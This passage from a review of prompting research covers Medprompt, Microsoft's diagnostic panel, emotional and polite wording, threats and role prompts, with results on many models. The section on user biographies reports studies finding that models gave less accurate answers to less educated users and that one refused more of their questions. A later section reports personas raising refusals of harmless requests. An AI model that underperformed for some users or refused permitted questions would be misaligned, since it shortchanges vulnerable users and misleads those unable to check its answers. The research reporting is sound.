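| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 |

On MedQA, random examples had raised GPT-4's score by 2.2 points, but they lowered o1-preview's by 1.4. Similar examples, which were meant to work better than random ones, lowered it further. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar questions in one prompt may have confused the model. Results on the other tests were mixed, with examples helping on the Japanese exam. On average, examples lowered scores slightly.

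These examples appear to have contained only answers, since the prompt template puts the answer letter directly after each question. The o1-preview conditions did not include examples with written-out reasoning, the part of Medprompt that helped GPT-4 most. The researchers regarded that part as built into the new model, and OpenAI advised against prompting for it. So the experiment shows that the effect of plain examples reversed, but it doesn't directly measure what happened to the 3.4-point gain from reasoning. Bare answers could also have led o1-preview to reason less, much as GSM8K's terse solutions seem to have done with Mathstral.

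The tailored description told the model what kind of exam it was taking and which subjects to expect, and asked it to think deeply. It helped a little on most tests. Because the description included a request for reasoning, the researchers also tested whether such requests still had an effect. They compared a prompt that described an emergency and asked for a quick answer with one that told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced longer reasoning, and scores 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on four of five tests.

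That comparison overstates the benefit of asking for more time, because a user would otherwise ask the plain question, not tell the model to hurry. Compared with the plain question, asking for more time gained 1.1 points on the Japanese exam and 0.2 on MedQA but lost 0.9 on the US sample exam. The average gain over the five tests was about 0.2 points. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024), however, found that step-by-step prompts still helped o1, so it is unsafe to conclude that o1's training already provided the full benefit of this technique, at least in medicine.

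### Why voting still helped

Voting was the only technique in the table that raised accuracy on all six tests. If voting had no effect, the chance of a rise on all six would be 1 in 64. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed the basic method in 2022 under the name self-consistency.

An example shows the model something about how to do the task, such as what an answer looks like or that it should reason first. It adds little once the model has learned the same thing in training. Voting relies on differences between runs rather than on giving the model information, and o1-preview's runs still differ because it always samples its text with some randomness.

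An example with invented numbers close to the MedQA results shows how this works. Suppose a model answers the same 92% of questions correctly in every run and the same 4% incorrectly. On the remaining 4%, it is right in 70% of its runs and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. A single run scores 92 + 0.7 × 4 = 94.8%. With five independent runs, the majority vote is correct on 84% of the uncertain questions, and the score rises to about 95.3%. Fifteen runs give 95.8%, and the score cannot exceed 96% with any number of runs. The actual scores for o1-preview were 94.9% with one run, 95.6% with five and 96.0% with fifteen.

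Voting can't help on questions the model always gets wrong, and it does harm on questions the model usually gets wrong but occasionally gets right. Its value on a later model therefore depends on how often the runs disagree and whether the most common answer is right. Better training could reduce the disagreement, but it doesn't do so automatically.

A fair comparison with GPT-4 requires the same number of runs. Five runs added 1.8 points for GPT-4 with the rest of Medprompt in place, and 0.7 points for o1-preview. These gains are 16% and 14% of the points between each model's baseline and a perfect score, so o1-preview's gain is smaller almost entirely because its baseline is higher. The real room for improvement may be even smaller, because Google researchers found that some MedQA questions are ambiguous, lack information or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

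Each further gain in accuracy cost much more. At October 2024 prices, Nori and colleagues put the cost of running all of MedQA at about $5 for GPT-4o with examples (88% accuracy), $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt (92%) and $500 for o1-preview with five votes (96%). A single run of o1-preview would cost about $100. The other four runs cost $400 and produced roughly nine more correct answers, or about $45 for each. A single run of o1-preview was also cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, so users of that older model were better off upgrading.

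### MAI-DxO and the models it runs on

Microsoft's next medical system was a larger scaffold for a harder task. A licensing exam question contains all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to find them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what the first one requests. A third judges the diagnosis, and the program adds up what the tests would have cost.

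The scaffold, called MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and a second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working without the panel, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

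Across all the cases, the panel saved o3 a lot of money but improved its accuracy much less.

| Set-up with o3 | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget gained 3.3 points over o3 alone, which was not statistically significant. Across all models, from companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, the average gain was 11 points, and weaker models gained more. Among the models that Nori and colleagues tested for significance, only o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models, showed no significant gain in accuracy. The researchers attribute this to high baselines. But o3 alone was still 21 points below a perfect score, which left room for an 11-point gain, so its high baseline can't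 be the whole explanation. Perhaps o3 already did much of what the panel was designed to add, such as considering several diseases before choosing one. The researchers also developed the panel mainly on GPT-4.1, an older kind of model that may need different help.

It is unclear how much of the saving required a panel. The prompt for the bare model told it to ask enough questions and request enough tests to reach a diagnosis but didn't mention money, while one of the panel's five roles is to save money. A sentence asking bare o3 to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved part of the same reduction, but that comparison is missing.

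Combining several panels added another 3.6 points and made the gain over o3 alone significant. A final panel chooses among the diagnoses because free-text answers are harder to count than letters, but the principle resembles Medprompt's vote. Ensembling therefore still helped a 2025 model, adding at least as much to o3's accuracy as the single panel did. Computing for the panel cost only about 15 cents per case. The main expense was the extra medical tests that the additional panels ordered.

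Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a new Microsoft evaluation, published in *Science* in October 2026. The headline result was 83% on the difficult journal cases, against 36% for general physicians with reference materials. That comparison combines the contributions of the scaffold and the model. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, partly separates them, attributing much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and a further gain to the scaffold. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the scaffold was still of some use on the newer models.

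But the gain may depend on how difficult the cases are. The 2025 paper warned that its results might not carry over to everyday medicine, because the journal picks complex cases for teaching and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition. The new study included emergency cases, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the scaffold's gains on those were limited.

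## Six short prompt additions retested on later models

Unlike Medprompt, many well-known prompting techniques add only a sentence or two to the question. Vaugrante and colleagues retested six of these additions, mostly on models newer than those in the original papers, and found almost no effect on accuracy. The reasons probably differ between additions. Later models may get the benefit of step-by-step reasoning without being asked for it, whereas emotional appeals had added very little to begin with.

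### The design of the retest

The September 2024 preprint covers five additions: "Let's think step by step", a description of an expert for the model to play, an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", a second copy of the question, and a short biography of the user. The journal version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), adds a sixth, an instruction to rephrase the question before answering it. It also adds two older open models, Vicuna and BLOOM.

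The questions come from five reasoning tests. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA ask about everyday facts, ScienceQA covers school science, and NumGLUE contains arithmetic word problems. The fifth is a set of cognitive reflection problems, which invite a quick but wrong answer. The researchers found so many faulty questions in the usual tests that they picked 150 sound ones from each by hand, 750 in total. In CommonsenseQA, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors that a few lines of code could detect.

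In June 2024, they gave these questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, with and without each addition. In every prompt, they asked the model to write its final answer after four hash signs. A program compared that answer with the correct one, GPT-4o judged the unclear cases, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They used a chi-squared test to compare the number of correct answers with and without the addition. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the addition had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

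### The results for each addition

The table shows the preprint's results, rounded and averaged over all six models and five tests.

| Addition | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 | 0.80 |
| Emotional appeal | +1 | 0.74 |
| Expert role | +1 | 0.21 |
| Biography of a very educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Biography of a very uneducated user | −1 | 0.27 |

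The step-by-step phrase changed what the models wrote without making them more accurate. GPT-4o's average reply grew from 531 to 931 characters, but its accuracy changed by only 0.01%. The phrase helped most on NumGLUE, where it added 2.8 points across the six models, but that gain was not significant. Llama 3 70B's 11-point fall on StrategyQA was significant by itself, but with 30 combinations of model and test, chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

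The retest of expert roles measured whether answers were correct, while the original study measured their quality. B. Xu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the technique, had a language model compare answers, and it rated those written with an expert role higher 48.5% of the time. The two results don't conflict, because answers can be fuller or better organized without being correct more often. The sample prompt in the preprint also describes a person with good common sense, which is a weak version of an expert. Other studies have tested roles more thoroughly.

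Repeating the question was the only addition that clearly helped, and only for the two Llama 3 models. The test statistics imply that each gained more than 5 points. The next largest gain was 2 points, for Claude 3 Opus. Vaugrante and colleagues call this a partial replication, since X. Xu and colleagues (2024) had reported gains on GPT-3.5 as well. However, those gains averaged less than 3 points, and a model with an accuracy near 80% on 750 questions must change by about 4 points for the difference to be significant. The retest could easily have missed a gain of the original size. A later paper, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), found consistent gains from repetition when models were not using reasoning.

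*Rephrase and Respond* (2023) argued that people often ask questions in ways that a model misreads, so the model should restate the question in its own terms. The shortest version of the prompt is "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." According to The Decoder's *New prompt technique could improve understanding between humans and LLMs*, this raised GPT-4's accuracy to almost 100% on some previously difficult tasks. The journal version of the retest reports that nearly all six additions generally made no significant difference. Its abstract gives no separate result for rephrasing, so the abstract alone doesn't show that rephrasing failed.

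The choice of questions also put rephrasing at a disadvantage. Rephrasing is mainly meant to clear up ambiguity, and the researchers had removed ambiguous questions by hand. This made the scores more reliable but excluded the cases where users would most need the technique, so a null result would be only weak evidence about the vague requests people type in practice.

### Emotional appeals added little from the start

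Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, wrote eleven phrases inspired by psychological theories of motivation. Some stress the importance of the task, and others encourage the model to believe in its abilities or stay determined. The researchers tested the phrases on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction, scored by accuracy, and harder tasks from BIG-Bench, scored on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a human expert gets 100.

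The table gives the average scores across the six models. A program called APE wrote the prompts in the last row, and people wrote the rest.

| Tasks | No phrase | Average phrase | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

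The 115% improvement that Li and colleagues report for BIG-Bench is almost certainly the average of two gains from the best phrase, 17% for the human-written prompts and 213% for APE's prompts. Applying the same method to all the Instruction Induction results gives exactly the 8.00% that the paper reports for those tasks. The 115% figure therefore depends both on picking the best phrase and on the baseline of 2.39 for APE's prompts, which is so close to random guessing that a rise of 5 points triples it.

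Vaugrante and colleagues put the average gain over all the phrases at 2.58% across all the tasks. On BIG-Bench it is 4.42%, or less than half a point. This calculation leaves out APE's prompts, which is somewhat unfair to the technique, because with those prompts even the average phrase more than doubled GPT-4's score, from 6.70 to 14.67. But GPT-4 scored 22.69 with a human-written prompt and no emotional phrase, so the phrase recovered only part of what the poor prompt had lost, and a user would gain more by fixing the prompt.

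The retest picked one of the phrases at random for each question, so it also measures the average effect of the phrases. It left out "Are you sure?", which models tended to answer instead of doing the task. No model or test showed a significant gain. The reported average of 1 point is probably rounded up, because a p-value of 0.74 on 4,500 pairs of answers corresponds to a third of a point at most. The retest couldn't detect an effect that small even with all the models combined, so it can't show that the gain disappeared after 2023. The original results are stronger evidence against the technique, because the gain was already tiny in them.

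Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and the ratings were 10.9% better on average when the prompts included emotional phrases. The retest measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this gain survives in later models.

Later studies of emotional wording agree that it hardly affects accuracy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six tests. They used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most scores stayed close to the baseline, and stronger wording ("I am extremely afraid") made little further difference on medical questions. The effects were larger on SocialIQA, a test about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently. On GSM8K, where the researchers also tested GPT-OSS, the changes ranged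 from −1.8 to +0.5 points, though baselines of around 95% left little room for a gain. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores more than any added sentence did, by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues still think emotional wording can be useful. They trained a small program to choose the emotion for each question, and it gave more reliable gains than a fixed emotion. But they didn't test the program with a matching set of unemotional sentences, so the benefit may come from choosing among several wordings rather than from emotion. In a separate test on questions designed to reveal flattery, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that accuracy changed by less than 2% in every category.

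### Politeness, threats and tips

Studies of politeness in prompts have found effects in both directions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions on a 50-question test. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency on a larger test. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in 5, although most of the differences were small and Google's Gemini showed no significant effect. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness raised performance on some questions and lowered it on others, and that the direction was hard to predict for a given question.

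In a larger follow-up with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) retested GPT-4o on a 50-question test. Very rude prompts averaged 82.6% over ten runs and very polite ones 82.2%, so the gap had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4. On 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap was 0.2 points. The advantage of rudeness had almost vanished without a change to a newer model, as one would expect if most of it was noise. OpenAI may also have updated GPT-4o between the two tests.

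The follow-up included threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." These had larger effects, but they raised accuracy on some models and lowered it on others. Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) again tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions, this time with an instruction to show step-by-step reasoning. The table gives each study's accuracy with a neutral prompt, followed by the change in points when the prompt contained a threat.

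| Model | May, neutral | May, threat | July, neutral | July, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | −2.1 | 87.8% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | −11.1 | 86.4% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | +1.3 | 90.1% | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | −6.7 | 88.3% | −1.2 |

The effect of a threat changed sign on three of the four models. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also reworded the threats and the neutral prompt and turned off Gemini's separate reasoning mode. Still, the May results gave no reason to expect the gain from threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash to last. The May statistics made that gain look more secure than it was, because Dobariya and Kumar ran the same questions ten times, which averages out randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add questions. A gain of 1.3 points on 570 questions is seven or eight questions, and another set of questions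 could give a different result.

GPT-5-nano's loss of 11 points in May is too large to dismiss in this way. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that the model treats threats as possible attempts at misuse and puts effort into safety checks, but they call their account of what happens inside the models speculative. Refusals would also lower the score, since accuracy here is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The loss did not recur when the model was instructed to reason in writing.

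Tone affected the length of replies more than their accuracy. In the July study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after a neutral prompt and 2,195 after a polite one, and users pay for those tokens. Tone may also affect how people judge the replies. *No Universal Courtesy* (Rohit Kumar, 2026), a study of 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages, reports that polite prompts raised the rated quality of answers by up to 11%, though not in every language or on every model.

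Some users also promise the model a tip. In an informal experiment from early 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to write stories of exactly 200 characters. The prompts offered $500, world peace or a lifetime supply of chocolate, or threatened a fine or death. A few incentives seemed to bring the stories closer to 200 characters, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. A second experiment, on the quality of GPT-4's writing, found no pattern.

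Although several of these studies appeared in 2026, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are all models from 2025, and GPT-4o is older still.

### User biographies and a safety finding

The biographies come from safety research and were not meant to improve answers. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that language models answered less accurately when a biography described the user as very uneducated rather than very educated. They called this sandbagging, a word that now more often refers to a model hiding its abilities in a test. If the effect is real, people who can't check an answer get worse answers, and these people could include those supervising a model that knows more than they do. One proposed cause is training on human feedback, in which raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match their own mistaken beliefs.

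Vaugrante and colleagues found no sign that models answer less accurately for less educated users. One of their user biographies introduced Dr. Linda Johnson, a molecular biologist with a Stanford degree, and another introduced Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who left school after third grade. Accuracy was 0.1 points higher with the uneducated users. The biographies did affect the models' wording. In one sample, Llama 3 8B began its reply to Jackson with "Shucks! I reckon I can give it a try!" and then answered correctly.

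But Perez and colleagues had used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The retest used commonsense, science and arithmetic problems, where a model has less opportunity to tell users what they may already believe. A failure to find the effect on these problems limits how widely it applies, but the effect may still occur on TruthfulQA.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, the last two of which were also in the retest. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when given a less educated user's biography than when given no biography. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the losses were smaller, and only Claude's were clearly significant. Perez and colleagues had no baseline without a biography and compared the two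 kinds of user only with each other.

Some of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. In some refusals it told users that the question was beyond their life experience. The finding by Perez and colleagues therefore has support on newer models, at least for questions about misconceptions. Neither of the later studies included a reasoning model, so it's unclear whether the effect persists in the models people use now.

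### How much the null results show

In the retest's baseline, the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, but models could still write any amount of text before the four hash signs. The baseline Kojima and colleagues used had demanded an immediate answer. The retest therefore shows that adding the phrase made little difference in 2024, but it doesn't measure the value of reasoning itself.

GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, since it often answered without written reasoning unless asked for it. The phrase did make it reason, but its accuracy didn't improve significantly. This is less surprising because three of the five tests mainly cover facts, common sense or science, where Sprague and colleagues found little benefit from written reasoning.

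Sample size is another limitation. Combining all six models and all five tests lowers the threshold for significance from roughly 9 points to about 1.7. The retest therefore rules out a large average benefit from the step-by-step phrase, expert roles or emotional appeals on these questions, but not a 3-point gain on a single model. A paired comparison would have made the test more sensitive without more data.

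The word "replication" may also mislead, because in psychology a failed replication suggests that the original finding was wrong. Here the models had changed too, and Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step phrase would still have worked on GPT-3. The journal version comes closer to rerunning the original experiments because it adds Vicuna and BLOOM, which Li and colleagues had used to test their emotional phrases.

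### Recommendations for later tests

Vaugrante and colleagues recommend checking test questions for errors, using enough questions for sound statistical analysis, and keeping the same tests across studies of similar techniques. When a technique has several wordings, they recommend reporting the average result, not only the best. They also recommend giving p-values for any result described as significant. According to the preprint, X. Xu and colleagues called their gains from repetition significant without giving p-values.

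The researchers also advise recording the exact model version and the date of each experiment, because developers can change a model without announcing it. They recommend testing several models and using harder questions as models improve, since scores on the cognitive reflection problems were already close to perfect. When they tried the automatic scoring methods of earlier papers, they found many errors, including cases in which the question itself influenced the language model grading the answer. They therefore recommend scoring rules made for each task, with checks by hand.

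They criticize Li and colleagues for testing emotional appeals on only 45 tasks, which they mistake for a small sample of questions. Each task is a collection of many questions. Their advice on sample size applies better to their own study, where they deliberately chose a few reliable questions over a larger number of doubtful ones. A convincing test of a technique expected to add 2 or 3 points needs reliable questions, and several times as many as they used.

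## Telling the model to act as an expert

A role prompt gives the model an identity, or persona, such as "You are a mathematician", before the question. Developers often put it in the system prompt, a message that comes before anything the user types. A role prompt could plausibly improve the model's answers because a language model learns from text by people of every level of competence and continues a text in keeping with what came before. If the prompt suggests that a mathematician is writing, the continuation should look more like a mathematician's work than a confused student's.

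In the retest by Vaugrante and colleagues, telling the model to act as an expert raised accuracy by only about one point on average. People who give advice on role prompts often confuse accuracy with the style and format of the answer, or with the refusal of harmful requests. Some of the disagreement about roles comes from papers that measured different outcomes.

### Two successes from 2023

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao et al., 2023) tested roles on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For mathematics, the researchers first told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students. The model replied in character, and they picked the best of several replies. They then put the first message and the chosen reply before every question. This beat asking the question alone on 10 of 12 tests. The table shows five of them.

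| Test | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Joining last letters | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |

Kong and colleagues concluded that giving the model a role implicitly prompts it to reason step by step. The three largest gains came on the tests where GPT-3.5 did not write out its reasoning unprompted: the last two in the table and a coin-flipping puzzle. The roles for these tests had little to do with expertise; for the coin puzzle, the model played a coin that always knows which side is up.

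The AQuA results for different roles also suggest that expertise explains only part of the gain. The police officer and farmer roles both scored 59.8%, a gain about 60% as large as the math teacher role's. The "math rookie" role scored 45.3%, well below the score for the plain question. So the model could imitate incompetence, as the rationale for role prompts predicts, but most of the improvement didn't require a role with math expertise. A gain that comes from prompting the model to reason should mostly disappear on later models that reason by default.

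The AQuA result doesn't fit this account perfectly, because GPT-3.5 already reasoned in writing on those questions and the role still added 10 points. But the researchers refined the role's wording on the same 254 questions they used to measure the gain. When told only to be a math teacher, the model scored 57.1%, nine more correct answers than without a role, which could be chance.

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed expert biography for each request and then answer as that expert. For a question about the structure of an atom, the biography described a physicist with an "in-depth understanding" of atoms. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of 500 pairs and the plain one in 23%, but this was a judgment of quality, not a test of accuracy. The expert answers were 28% longer, at 138 words on average, and language models that act as judges tend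 to favor longer answers. A generic instruction to answer as an expert in the field did not change the length.

### A study that reversed its conclusion

The largest early study of how roles affect accuracy has two versions with opposite findings. In the first, *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested 162 roles (112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as friend or mother) on three small open models (Flan-T5-XXL, Llama 2 7B and OPT-IML 1.3B). They reported that specifying a role improved performance on 2,457 multiple-choice questions from MMLU by at least 20% over a prompt with no role.

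The final version, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, came out in 2024. It tested the same number of roles on 2,410 questions, using nine models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. This time, no role did better than the prompt without one.

The choice of models is a more likely cause of the reversal than the wording of the request for an answer, which doesn't explain it because each version used the same wording in prompts with and without a role. In 2023, the gain from the best role was highly significant for Llama 2 (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²) but barely significant for Flan-T5 (p = 0.029). The final version kept Flan-T5, dropped Llama 2 and OPT, and added newer models.

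Later training may therefore have removed a real gain. But the final version doesn't retest Llama 2 or OPT, and it uses a different number of questions and differently worded prompts. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't show whether the gain disappeared in newer models or the 20% was too high to begin with.

Roles change a model's answers but don't reliably make them more accurate. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave 162 personas to seven models and compared them with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". On every model and dataset, results varied more between personas than between rewordings.

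### Contrary evidence on accuracy

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much better results for expert roles. They combined a role with a request to think step by step and tested 20 models, none of them a reasoning model. The newest was GPT-4.1, from 2025. Across seven tests, the combination beat both the plain question and the step-by-step request alone in about two-thirds of cases, by as much as 44 points.

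Those figures use the best role and position in the prompt for each model and test, chosen after seeing the scores. GPT-4.1 mini and nano were each tested with eight roles in three positions, or 24 combinations. If none of the 24 had any effect, the best would still beat an average score by about 5 points on AQuA, assuming independent errors. The actual gains over the better baseline were 1.2 and 2.0 points.

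The 44-point gain probably reflects a scoring problem. Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on AQuA with the step-by-step phrase and 67.3% when a role was added. The lower score is close to the 20% expected from guessing, yet the model solved more than 85% of GSM8K problems without a role, so it could do some mathematics. The scoring program took the first letter in a reply that could be an answer, so it could misread replies that discussed several options before choosing one. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Gemma's score fell from 85.4% with the plain question to 51.4% with a role, which probably doesn't reflect a change in what the model knew either.

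Khan and colleagues also tried roles that should not help. Most lowered accuracy. GPT-4o mini scored 20.1% on AQuA as a poet, but 79.5% as a politician, slightly above the 78.7% it scored in its best expert role. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" usually lowered scores too. As with the math rookie, it seems easier to make a model worse with a role than to make it better, perhaps because instruction-tuned models already try to answer competently without a role.

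### PRISM and the cost in accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured all three outcomes in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote 12 personas, including a mathematician, a software engineer and a "safety monitor", in lengths from about five to 150 tokens. They measured accuracy on MMLU and the quality of written answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that another language model grades from 1 to 10. They also used three tests to measure how often models refused harmful requests. The table shows the scores without and with the matching persona.

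| Model | MMLU accuracy | Judged quality | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9% → 62.0% |

Hu and colleagues rank Mistral as the least optimized for following system prompts and Llama as the most. Accuracy losses and refusal gains both grow in that order. They suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, so both effects are larger in models with more training in following instructions. In their tests on MMLU, long personas also reduced accuracy more than short ones.

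Llama's 22-point loss needs a different explanation, at least in part. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. For those questions, Hu and colleagues used their "helpful assistant" persona in place of an expert. With the same persona, Llama lost only 6 points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects. The test compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question, without having it write an answer. A persona could distort those probabilities without affecting what the model would have written. Mistral's and Qwen's losses of 1.4 and 2.7 points are more believable, and with 14,042 questions they are too large to be chance.

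These results give weaker support to the claim that personas improve style. Hu and colleagues report better scores in five of MT-Bench's eight categories, including writing and information extraction, and worse scores in mathematics, coding and the humanities. But each category has only ten questions, and Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories.

They also tested two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Personas of any kind raised the judged scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a persona with expertise in the subject did no better than an unrelated character. On MMLU, the matching expert persona lowered one model's score by 2.6 points and the other's by 18.2. Because these models learned by imitation, they may not represent reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

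Hu and colleagues built PRISM to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and judges which answer is better. PRISM then trains a small add-on to reproduce the answers that the persona improved, and a second component learns when to turn it on. On Qwen, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7%, raised judged quality to 7.76 and raised refusals to 63.7%, all without a persona in the prompt. A developer could deliberately train the useful part of a role prompt into a model this way. On Llama, judged quality rose but the refusal rate did not change.

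### Style: more depth, less clarity

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on style in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*. They gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Average of all six |
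|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Specialist matched to the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Roles made answers longer, more technical, more cautious and harder to read. The average score barely changed because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancelled out. Telling the model to act as a specialist in the question's field scored slightly higher than giving it no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Someone with chest pain may want a cardiologist's caution, but someone asking how interest rates affect inflation mostly wants a clear answer.

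These grades are one model's judgments, and an answer can seem expert because of impressive but false details. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) therefore treats unsupported claims about the real world as a possible drawback of personas, to weigh against any added depth.

### Refusals depend on what the role says

The safety monitor persona in the PRISM study raised Qwen's refusal rate on one set of 79 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from about 55% to 70%. But its description included an explicit safety instruction, to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". Averaged over all 12 personas, refusal rates on Mistral, Qwen and Llama stayed within one percentage point of the baseline, so having a role did not make these models safer in general. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning refused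 almost nothing with any persona, and Hu and colleagues think that this training had erased their earlier safety training.

A role can also make refusals less accurate. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with personas followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the baseline at the start of conversations. Their handling of harmful requests moved closer to the baseline as the conversations went on. A test with only harmful requests would miss the refusals of harmless ones, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states a similar concern about system prompts in general, that they mostly change how readily a model refuses rather than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

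Assigning a role may affect refusals less in more capable models. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, which tested 16 models with personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. Expert roles could have a different effect, especially if they explicitly mention safety.

### Choosing the best role in advance

Choosing the right role for each question might help even if roles don't help on average. Zheng and colleagues found that always choosing the best of 162 roles would raise accuracy considerably, but this result is misleading because, with so many roles, some will be right by luck. If each role independently had a 3% chance of producing the correct answer, at least one would succeed on 99% of questions.

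The study tried to predict the best role for each question by matching roles to the question's wording or subject, training a separate classifier, and letting the model choose. In the paper's final version, these methods were often no better than picking a role at random. The 2023 version had found no significant overall difference between roles from the question's field and roles from other fields.

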